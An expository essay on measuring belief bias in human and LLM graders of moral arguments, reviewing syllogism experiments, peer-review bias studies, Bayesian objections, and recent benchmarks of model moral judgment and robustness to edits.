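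In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit proposed that belief affects only how willing people are to say "valid", not their reasoning. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, explain the proposal with *signal detection theory*. Each argument gives a reader an impression of strength, and the reader calls it valid if the impression exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is lower for believable conclusions, the reader will accept more of them, whether or not they follow from the premises.

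In the simplest version of the theory, the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments is

*d*′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F),

where H is the share of valid arguments that people accept, F is the share of invalid ones they accept, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the first experiment by Stephens and colleagues, 38 students accepted 83% of valid and 56% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. For unbelievable conclusions, the figures were 71% and 37%. The difference between valid and invalid is 27 points in one case and 34 in the other, which looks like better reasoning about unbelievable conclusions. But *d*′ comes to about 0.80 and 0.89, which is much closer to equal. Most of the effect is a shift in the threshold.

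Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied that the same data could arise if believable arguments felt stronger and the threshold didn't move. To separate the two explanations, Stephens and colleagues gave 40 students only arguments with believable conclusions and 39 others only arguments with unbelievable ones. They reasoned that each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, so a general feeling of strength would cancel out. The group with believable conclusions still accepted 58% of invalid arguments, compared with 34% in the other group. Stephens and colleagues concluded that belief moves the threshold.

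That conclusion depends on the groups having adjusted as expected. Every student first practised on four abstract problems, two of them valid, and may have kept the threshold they used there. The finding of equal ability also depends on a complex model that uses the students' confidence ratings, because the simple formula gives a *d*′ of 0.71 for the believable group and 1.09 for the other group.

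*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 people and found that the believability of a conclusion did not generally affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. It did for some people, depending on their reasoning ability.

The dispute matters for testing graders because the two kinds of bias produce different patterns of scores. Suppose that damaging an argument should lower its score by three marks. A grader with a lower standard for "angling is wrong" might give the case against angling an 8 and its damaged version a 5, and give an equally strong case for angling a 6 and its damaged version a 3. It would pass every deletion test and fail only the mirror-image comparison. A grader that reasons less carefully about conclusions it agrees with might score the same four texts 8, 7, 6 and 3, because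 it overlooks most of the damage to the case against angling. A ceiling on the scale could also produce the second pattern, which is another reason to start with arguments that score in the middle.

### Syllogisms about abortion

Vladimíra Čavojová, Jakub Šrol and Magdalena Adamus applied the method to a moral question in *My Point is Valid, Yours is Not* (2018). Real-life arguments for opposing views are rarely equally good, as Jarrett (2018) points out in *"My-side bias" makes it difficult for us to see the logic*. The design solves this problem because two syllogisms with the same structure are equally valid whatever they are about.

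The 387 participants, mostly university students in Slovakia and Poland, first reported their attitudes to abortion. They then judged 36 syllogisms with neutral, pro-choice or pro-life content, taking the premises as true. Skeptophilia's *The danger of myside bias* (2018) illustrates the task with this invalid argument: all fetuses are human beings, and some human beings should be protected, so some of those who should be protected are fetuses. If the only humans who should be protected were adults, the premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false. But a reader who opposes abortion already accepts the conclusion and may not notice that it doesn't follow.

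People had trouble accepting valid arguments against their own view and rejecting invalid ones for it. Their attitudes were the strongest predictor of this bias, even after Čavojová and colleagues controlled for each person's performance on neutral syllogisms. The effect was modest and, according to Jarrett, seemed larger among people with more pro-life attitudes.

Accounts of the study differ on how training in logic affected the bias. Jarrett reports that the bias was greater among people who had some training, while Skeptophilia says it was the same with or without training. Neither account suggests that training in logic makes a grader less biased.

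Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, gave similar problems to psychology students in Argentina. One group of 115 judged syllogisms about facts, and another of 111 judged syllogisms of the same logical forms about abortion. Massolo and Traversi report how often the students were right. The table shows those results converted into how often students working alone accepted each kind of argument.

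| Argument | Facts | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, agreeable conclusion | 83% | 66% |
| Valid, disagreeable conclusion | 63% | 65% |
| Invalid, agreeable conclusion | 49% | 38% |
| Invalid, disagreeable conclusion | 12% | 23% |

Arguments about abortion produced less bias than arguments about plain facts, even though abortion is a heated moral topic. Agreement made a difference of one point for valid arguments about abortion and 15 points for invalid ones, compared with 37 points for invalid arguments about facts.

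We can't tell from these figures how large the moral effect is, because 92% of the second group supported abortion rights. The "agreeable" arguments were therefore nearly always the same few pro-abortion ones, and each cell of the design had only two syllogisms. If one of those was confusing, its difficulty would look like an effect of attitude. Čavojová and colleagues had both opponents and supporters judge the same arguments, so a confusing item would affect both sides. A test of a single LLM judge is more like the Argentinian study, because it has only one grader and perhaps only one view. Such a test needs many pairs of arguments, ideally with neutral versions of each.

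Massolo and Traversi also had students discuss the problems in small groups. The groups accepted fewer invalid arguments with agreeable conclusions, 25% instead of 38%, but more with disagreeable conclusions, 35% instead of 23%. In the abortion task, the groups' answers tended to follow the majority. It is therefore worth checking whether judges already share an opinion before pooling their judgments to remove bias.

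Syllogisms are an artificial way to argue about morality, and the bias may be worse in ordinary prose. In a separate test with 138 people, Massolo and Traversi found significantly more myside bias in judgements of informal arguments than of formal ones. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites several studies in which people rated everyday arguments as better when the claims matched their attitudes. But it is harder to be sure that everyday arguments for the two sides were equally strong.

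### The same methods with opposite results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested the idea by asking 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal to assess a short paper, and 67 replied. The paper described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles reduces their interest once the rewards stop. Many behaviourists firmly denied that it does.

Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. Mahoney made the results welcome or unwelcome to behaviourists by swapping two sets of data and the labels on their curves. A third group read no results. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

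| Results | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Unwelcome | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| None shown | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Reviewers who saw welcome results and those who saw unwelcome ones read identical methods, so their ratings should have matched. An accidental error in the paper provided further evidence. It said that eight children had been divided into equal groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of 12 reviewers (25%) with welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of 14 (71.4%) with unwelcome results. Reviewers evidently looked harder for faults, or were more willing to mention them, when they disliked the results.

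The groups were small, so this evidence is uncertain. Methods ratings differed significantly between welcome and unwelcome results (p < 0.05), but a comparison of all five groups found no significant difference. Reviewers' agreement with one another about the methods was only 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although they had expected 0.69.

The test with two further groups was closer to a conclusion reversal. Both groups read ambiguous results, which the paper interpreted as favouring behaviourism in one version and contradicting it in the other. The conclusion made no significant difference. Ratings of the methods averaged 2.5 with the welcome interpretation and 2.7 with the unwelcome one. This could mean that reviewers react more to unwelcome data than to unwelcome claims. But recommendations for both versions were so low, at 0.5 and 1.4, that an unwelcome conclusion could not have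 lowered them much.

A larger experiment by Emerson and colleagues agrees with Mahoney's main result. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers for two medical journals read a trial that reported either a positive finding or no difference. They gave the methods higher scores in the positive version and found more errors in the no-difference version. However, a null result isn't the opposite of a positive one, and the reviewers may have favoured the more newsworthy finding, whatever they believed about the treatment.

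### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

These experiments treat a person's opinion as fixed and test how it affects their judgement of arguments. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found that moral opinions can be surprisingly flexible. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime.

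The clipboard was rigged so that when people turned back to the first page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the board and exposed reworded statements underneath. Two of the statements they then read aloud had been reversed, for instance to say that surveillance should be permitted instead of forbidden. Their ratings were unchanged, so each person appeared to have taken the opposite view.

Over half of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of people accepted at least one. When asked to explain their answers, 53% argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of what they had originally marked, according to three raters who didn't know the original answers. The average undetected reversal moved the person's position by 4.4 points, and people missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme answers, 1 or 9.

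This study shows that people can produce sensible reasons for a conclusion they didn't reach by those reasons, though it doesn't measure belief bias, because nobody in it graded an argument. The students at Plymouth sometimes seemed to do the same, citing irrelevant details when they followed belief over logic. A grader's written explanation is therefore weak evidence of what determined its score. An LLM judge may praise the "clear link between pain and wrongness" in the angling argument, but an experimenter still has to reverse the conclusion to find out whether the score depends on that link.

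The results also make it harder to sort human graders into supporters and opponents. If a questionnaire misclassifies some graders, or if their opinions shift during the experiment, the measured effect of belief will tend to be too small. Asking graders about the same view twice, some time apart and in different words, would help identify those whose answers are stable.

### Belief bias in language models

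Language models learn from text written by people, so they could pick up the same habit. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) predicted that models would be more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, and found such content effects. Models have improved a great deal since then, especially at formal reasoning, so this result may not describe a current judge, but it is a reason to test one.

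The paper reports that people accept about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. That matches the first Plymouth experiment, in which 24 students each judged one such argument, but the share was about two thirds in the two larger experiments that followed. A model that accepted 70% of these arguments would look much less biased than people against the 90% figure, but about equally biased against the later one.

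An experimenter can send each version of the argument to a model in a separate conversation, so that no score influences another. This is harder with people, because someone who has just scored the case against angling will remember it when they see the reversed version, and may give that version a low score to be consistent. The experimenter can also ask for the model's own view of angling in further conversations, with the question worded both ways, and check whether its scores favour that view.

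On political topics, changing a name in one argument can produce a more closely matched pair than writing two arguments. "The minister hid a donation from a company she regulates, so she should resign" gives the same reasons whichever party the minister belongs to. If a judge scores it higher for one party than for the other, the difference can't come from the structure or quality of the prose. This example tests favouritism towards a party rather than towards a moral principle, so it would supplement arguments about subjects like angling.

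A model that passes a test on syllogisms may still judge moral arguments poorly. It may recognise the format and work through the logic, then rely on a general impression when it scores a page of prose. The angling argument, with four premises and two possible conclusions, is a better test of how a model scores prose, provided that the experimenter repeats the design on many topics, with some conclusions the model accepts and some it rejects.

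### Is it a mistake to use what one already believes?

Calling all of this bias assumes that a good judge ignores prior beliefs, which many philosophers and psychologists deny. In *Bayesian* reasoning, which updates probabilities in light of evidence, prior beliefs properly affect how much one trusts new evidence. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* presents a probabilistic model of giving more weight to arguments for one's own side, and shows that this is rationally justified under certain conditions.

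A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a new study is equally likely to be sound, in which case its result is correct, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. If the reviewer was already confident of the result with probability *p*, then after reading it

P(sound) = 0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.25).

A reviewer who is 80% sure that rewards don't harm interest should put the chance that the study is sound at 62% if its result agrees with that view and 29% if it disagrees. So Mahoney's reviewers may have had some reason to suspect a hidden fault in methods that produced an unwelcome result, and to search harder for it. That would not justify overlooking the impossible group sizes, which appeared in every version.

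Something similar applies to moral arguments. If P2 (causing pain merely for amusement is wrong) has no exceptions, P1, P2 and P3 together guarantee that angling is wrong. The probability that all three are true then can't exceed the probability that angling is wrong:

P(P1 and P2 and P3) ≤ P(angling is wrong).

A reader who is 90% sure that angling is fine must therefore think there is at most a 10% chance that all three premises are true. That reader should doubt at least one of them, and may fairly give the argument a low mark on whether its premises are acceptable.

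None of this justifies a low score for support, because support is judged by taking the premises as given. So in the task the Plymouth students were given, it was an error to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was unbelievable.

Evans himself has questioned whether this was the right task. In *Uncertain deduction* (2015), he and his colleagues argue that assuming the premises and sorting statements into true and false is a poor match for reasoning in real life. It usually takes special training, so the high error rates of untrained people are no surprise. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue that a theory of reasoning that deals in probabilities doesn't need to contrast logic with belief. People who fail the syllogism test may be competently judging how likely the conclusion is, rather than whether it follows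 from the premises.

The objection is strongest against mirror-image arguments that weigh considerations. Suppose one argument opposes angling because it hurts fish, and the other defends it because it gives people peace. A reader who cares much more about animals than about relaxation will find the first better supported. That difference may reflect a considered view of how much each reason matters instead of a preference for the conclusion. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using mirror-image arguments that apply strict rules, like the two about pastimes, and telling the grader to assume the premises are true. The results will then be less informative about ordinary moral argument, where few rules are strict.

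Conclusion reversal survives the objection because both versions contain the same considerations. Write P for the premises and C for the conclusion. Whatever a reader believed beforehand,

P(C | P) + P(not-C | P) = 1.

If the premises raise a reader's confidence that angling is wrong from 20% to 60%, they must lower confidence that it is not wrong from 80% to 40%. The same premises can't strengthen both conclusions, whatever the reader believed beforehand, so a grader that gives the angling argument an 8 with either conclusion has made a mistake.

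A low score for the original and a high score for the reversal is harder to interpret. The premises might move someone who loves angling from 5% to 20% confidence that it is wrong, leaving them 80% confident that it isn't. If that person scores each version by how likely the conclusion now seems, the original gets a 2 and the reversal an 8. Those scores are coherent as measures of confidence but the wrong way round as measures of support, since the premises made the first conclusion more likely and the second less likely. The instructions therefore have to ask how far the premises justify the conclusion, separately from how likely the conclusion is. Asking for both scores lets a grader record its own opinion elsewhere.

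## How do automated graders do on moral and philosophical arguments?

Most of the graders tested so far scored syllogisms, student essays or research papers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains material closer to the angling argument, namely critiques of positions in ethics, politics, philosophy of mind, decision theory and AI safety. The researchers assume that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on whether an objection to it is good.

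### Rating critiques

The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions. Six people rated them, though unevenly: Emery Cooper rated 946 and the next most active rater 211. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and some of these went in because the best LLM judges disagreed about them. Each critique gets seven scores from 0 to 1:

- *Centrality*: how much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false.
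- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: how much of the critique is true.
- *Clarity*: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- *Dead weight*: how much of the text contributes nothing to the critique.
- *Single issue*: whether it keeps to one point.
- *Overall*: how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality is close to what premise ablation measures. In an example from the rating instructions, the position is that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that Z follows from either, which makes Z 75% likely. Refuting X lowers Z to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. This calculation reverses Yanal's method of combining support. With the figures used earlier for the angling argument, an attack on P1 (hooked fish feel pain) would have a centrality of 0.64/0.84, or 0.76, and an attack on P4 (lost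 fishing line kills water birds) only 0.04/0.84, or 0.05. An experimenter could ask a grader how central each premise is, then delete the premises one at a time and check whether the grader's support score falls more when the deleted premise is one it rated more central.

Multiplying a critique's strength by its centrality gives a measure of how far it refutes the position. Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on this product, because raters often couldn't tell whether a critique was a weak attack on something important or a strong attack on something minor.

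The instructions also count an irrelevant sentence as dead weight, which may lower the overall score but shouldn't change the product. Failed arguments shouldn't change the product either. A critique that is 90% wrong but makes one decisive point should usually get the same product as the decisive point alone, so a judge that follows the instructions can't show dilution in the product.

### How well do experts and models agree?

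To test how much the ratings depend on the rater, four people separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, and nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

Three large disagreements remained after discussion. One concerned the view that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only other people's actions can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removes their legs at birth, and suggests it is odd to call the first free to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each rater found the comparison. This is the difficulty Blair saw with sufficiency in moral arguments.

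Cooper and colleagues then had more than 40 language models score the critiques. They compared how each model and Emery Cooper ordered pairs of critiques of the same position. If her overall scores for a pair are *r*₁ > *r*₂, the model is penalized *r*₁ − *r*₂ for reversing her order, half that for scoring the two equally and nothing for matching her order.

| Judge | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
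| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Random scores lose about half of the available difference, so a judge that got every pair backwards would lose about 0.35. GPT-5 lost roughly 23% of that maximum. The margins of error are near 0.02, too wide to separate the top few models. Newer and larger models generally did better, and since all of these date from 2025 or earlier, current ones may well do better still. Letting a model reason at length before scoring made little difference. It slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1's loss, to 0.086, and worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

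A good rank here still only shows agreement with another rater. Cooper and colleagues point out that a judge could achieve it by recognising writing style instead of following the arguments, because the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and the model-written ones are mostly weak.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Two critiques in the dataset offer a closer look at whether a judge follows the reasoning. Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can establish a moral conclusion. The position under attack claims to have found an exception:

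1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and according to the position, both premises are factual. According to both critiques, the argument is valid but does not get from "is" to "ought". In the first critique, this is because premise 1 already contains an "ought". In the second, the "ought" is in premise 2, which has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it.

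The first critique is wrong. Premise 1 only reports what someone believes, and a person who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. The same person would have to reject premise 2 once they knew that Aunt Dahlia had any beliefs about what people ought to do. Three experts gave the first critique overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, with full marks for correctness. Its explanation described premise 1 as a statement about a belief, but still treated the "ought" inside that belief as enough to make the argument fail. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing a model worked examples first made its reasoning more thorough and prevented some such errors.

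The pair resembles a perturbation test because the critiques have the same target, opening sentence and conclusion. Only the reason differs, much as in the on-topic swap for P3.

But nobody designed the pair as a test, and it lacks the controls of a paired design. The good critique is about 95 words long and the bad one 28, so a judge that rewarded detail alone would also score the good one higher. Cooper and colleagues don't report the score Opus 4 gave the good critique. If it was 1.0, the model ranked the two correctly but got the gap between their scores badly wrong. If it was 0.8, the model got the ranking wrong too. Cooper and colleagues also picked the example because the error was so large, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

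A controlled version would be easy to write, with one critique ending "after all, premise 1 is already a moral claim" and the other ending "after all, premise 2 is already a moral claim". Because the two would differ by only one digit, length and style couldn't explain a difference in score. Moving "after all" to the end of the sentence would be the neutral edit.

### Editing the case instead of the argument

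Four studies from 2026 make controlled edits to moral texts, but they edit cases rather than arguments. A model reads about a situation and gives advice, delivers a verdict or lists what matters morally. The experimenter then changes the description of the situation, the text around it or the instructions. The model never rates how well a set of premises supports a fixed conclusion, and none of the studies deletes a premise from a moral argument and has an LLM judge score it again.

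#### Small talk and bad smells

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice on one of 200 dilemmas. Each dilemma comes with one consideration for an action and one against. The advisers were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge scored their replies from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its scores exactly matched human labels 86% of the time.

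In some conversations the user made small talk, such as a remark about the lovely weather, before asking for a final answer, which had no effect on any model's advice. In others the user added a relevant fact. One user, who was wondering whether to expose a resort's misconduct, mentioned that armed guards would search everyone's devices at the ferry. Facts like this moved the advice in the direction they pointed, by as much as 0.66 on average. The main exception was in dilemmas about AI agents, where Claude's advice moved by only 0.15 when a new fact favoured acting.

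The two kinds of addition aren't well matched, though. A language model wrote the relevant facts, often several sentences long, to change the adviser's mind, while the irrelevant additions, such as a remark about the weather, were obviously not reasons.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used additions harder to ignore. They took 30 short stories and 30 images from psychological datasets, a third pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. A story might describe a picnic or a foul smell. They put a story or image before each moral question and tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models.

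The largest effect came from questions where the model chooses between an action that follows a common moral rule and one that breaks it. Shaw and colleagues measured

P(follows the rule) / (P(follows the rule) + P(breaks the rule)),

using the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, unpleasant stories lowered this by over 30% on average, even when the right choice was obvious.

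That figure comes from one small model, Llama, whose score fell after every kind of story. Across all the models, unpleasant stories lowered the score by at most a little over 10% compared with neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop came from reading any story at all. Without the neutral stories for comparison, it would have looked like an effect of mood. GPT-4.1's changes were often too small to be statistically significant. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it increased the effect for two of the model families. Letting them reason first reduced the effect on easy questions but didn't remove it.

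It is also debatable whether the stories were irrelevant. Shaw and colleagues rewrote them in the second person and joined each to its question with the word "Later", making the reader the person in the story. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that someone who had just dealt with a messy roommate might be in a bad mood and act accordingly. That is a reasonable guess about what the person *would* do, but the question was what they *should* do. Shaw and colleagues accept that moral irrelevance is partly subjective.

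#### Did the models still see what mattered?

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tried the same written stories on eight newer and mostly much larger models, with more reassuring results. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short invented cases on themes such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again with a story placed before the case, with irrelevant details added to it, or after an unrelated chat.

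A program turned each feature into a vector **u** and compared it with a feature **v** from the other list by *cosine similarity*,

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases, which served as a floor, averaged between 0.57 and 0.69 depending on the model. The number of features often changed, but their content seemed to stay much the same. As a check on the measure, Kilov and colleagues ran a tiny model with half a billion parameters, and in several conditions it fell to the floor or below.

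The measure can evidently detect a collapse, but it would probably miss the loss of one feature, which can be decisive in an argument. The program finds the best match for each feature and averages the scores. If nine out of ten features match at 0.86 and the tenth is missing, so that its best match is only 0.61, the average is still 0.835. A stricter test would compare the noisy lists with a second list for the same clean case. It would also remove an important feature and measure how far the similarity drops.

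Kilov and colleagues also warn that a model could pass by giving the same generic list for every case. Their floor offers some protection against this, because such a model's lists would also match for unrelated cases, which would put its floor close to 1.

#### Deleting a sentence that doesn't matter

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests deletion, among other edits, on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then edited the posts. The small edits deleted one sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant sentence. Other edits retold the story from a different viewpoint or added a persuasive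 remark.

The table shows how often the verdict changed. The last column gives the share of unedited posts on which three runs of the same model did not all agree.

| Model | Small edits | New viewpoint | Persuasive remark | Unedited posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
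| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits mostly fall within the models' ordinary noise. But the last column overstates the noise for this comparison, because it counts a post if any of three runs differs, while the other columns compare one new verdict with the majority of three. When a model's verdicts vary between two options, the any-of-three figure is between 1.5 and 3 times the chance that one more run would differ from the majority. GPT-4.1's 3.9% therefore becomes about 1% to 3%, well below the 7.3% for small edits. By the same calculation, the small edits also changed Claude's and Qwen's verdicts slightly more often than noise would, and only DeepSeek's result is unclear.

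These deletions are neutral edits rather than premise ablation, because Gemini had to preserve the central conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that it had done so in every one. The low rates suggest that models aren't overly sensitive to the removal of a minor detail, but they don't show how models respond when the deleted sentence decides the case.

#### Order, viewpoint and instructions

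Tennant and colleagues also swapped the order of the considerations for and against. The order had no significant effect when the user gave both in one message. When the user gave them in separate messages, with a reply in between, all four models leaned towards whichever came second. Between 13% and 22% of recommendations flipped with the order, depending on the model. Cost limited the experiment to one random seed per model, so some flips may be random variation, but random variation wouldn't consistently favour the later consideration.

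The single-message result is encouraging, and it is the more relevant one because a grader normally reads a whole argument at once. A grader that discusses an argument with its author premise by premise might do worse.

Stating an opinion had a smaller effect on average. When the user first said what they thought they should do, GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on the two-point scale, though individual shifts reached 1.5. Claude showed no significant shift. A grader might similarly raise its score for an argument when told that the user agrees with the conclusion.

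The Reddit posts show that giving an opinion can also hurt the narrator's case. In one, a man questions his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong. Three of the four models at first blamed no one, but all three blamed him when a statement that he had done nothing wrong replaced his closing question. Across all the posts, remarks of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

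Retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, the most of any edit to the text. These changes may not all be errors, since people tend to present themselves favourably and a reader may sensibly discount a first-person account. That justification is weaker for arguments. Changing "I think angling is wrong because" to "some people think angling is wrong because" leaves the premises and conclusion unchanged, so the support score should stay the same.

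Changing the instructions had about as much effect. On 100 unedited posts, asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5%. Dropping the instructions and letting the models answer freely changed 55%. In a sample of 1,200 edited and unedited posts, the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% when the models answered freely.

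van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions matter more than anything else they varied. Part of that is due to sampling. The posts for this experiment had equal numbers of four verdicts, whereas in the full collection over half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those are much the most stable. Any change at all would have flipped more verdicts in the smaller sample. The differences between models are harder to explain away, since moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's on the same posts. Anyone testing a grader of arguments should therefore try at least two layouts of the prompt before blaming the model for a result.

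### Philosophers, the public and models

A grader can give stable scores and still miss the morally relevant parts of a text, so it also matters how well models find those parts compared with people. Two papers from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Seth Lazar co-authored both, as well as MORPH-1K, so the two papers don't come from rival groups.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, compared six models with members of the public. The first experiment used 12 published moral cases. The second used 12 new cases, which buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and added answers from professional philosophers. In each experiment, nearly 600 crowd workers read pairs of answers and chose the better one on criteria such as identifying and weighing the relevant features.

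The analysis gave each source of answers a score β and set the public's score to 0. The chance that a judge prefers a model's answer to the public's is then 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β)). The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into these chances and leaves out differences that weren't statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
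| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models beat the public on the published cases. On the new cases, none did, and three did worse than the public. Kilov and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant details in the new cases. But the new cases also couldn't have been in the models' training data, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also slightly favoured people, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer.

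The philosophers did no better than the public on any measure. Training in philosophy may not help people notice that someone is hurt or has broken a promise, or it may help and the crowd workers who did the judging couldn't tell. The same workers judged the models, so the models' results also depend on how well those workers recognize quality.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) mainly respond to different pessimistic evidence, from a benchmark called MoReBench. Tennant and colleagues also took their dilemmas from this benchmark. Philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each dilemma, listing the points a good analysis should make, and the models' analyses covered only about 60% to 75% of those points. Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers had to list everything worth mentioning, while the models had to write an answer. They therefore had models write marking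 schemes too, and measured how much of the philosophers' schemes these covered.

| Model | Points covered by its analysis | Points covered by its marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

The models' schemes also contained more than twice as many points of their own as the philosophers' schemes. 44% of the philosophers' schemes broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models match or exceed experts at identifying and weighing moral considerations.

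The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because the schemes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have most of the relevant knowledge. It could also mean that the measure is easy to satisfy, since a long list that mentions consequences, honesty, consent and alternatives will match many points in almost any dilemma. Checking a scheme written for one dilemma against the philosophers' scheme for another would show how much of the 86.2% is generic. A weakness in the count of extra points is that GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its own schemes came out furthest ahead, by more than four to one.

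The two papers differ in almost everything that could affect the answer:

| | *Discerning What Matters* | *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six from 2024 and early 2025 | Mostly newer ones, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Cases | Relevant features hidden among details (second experiment) | Dilemmas, some of which state a reason for and against |
| Task | Find and weigh the features, then reach a conclusion | List what a good analysis should mention |
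| Human side | The public and philosophers | Philosophers |
| Who judged | Crowd workers, by preference | A language model, by coverage |

Both results could be right. Models may know nearly every consideration that philosophers would list, and some older models may still have picked out the wrong details from a cluttered story. Neither result concerns whether a given set of premises is enough for a conclusion. A grader that can think of ten more considerations about fishing may even do worse, if it scores the argument it could have made instead of the one it was given.

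### What carries over from verdicts to support scores?

Suppose someone tells a model that they plan to take up angling and asks whether it would be wrong. The model should consider that hooked fish may feel pain even if the message doesn't mention it, so its verdict shouldn't depend on whether the message does. But if the model is grading an argument that angling is wrong, it should lower the support score when the premise that hooked fish feel pain is removed.

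| Edit to the angling text | Verdict on angling | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete P1 (hooked fish feel pain) | Steady, if the model already accepts P1 | Falls |
| Replace the conclusion with its opposite | Steady | Falls to near the bottom |
| Add "Fishing licences are sold online" | Steady | Steady |
| Retell it in the third person | Steady | Steady |

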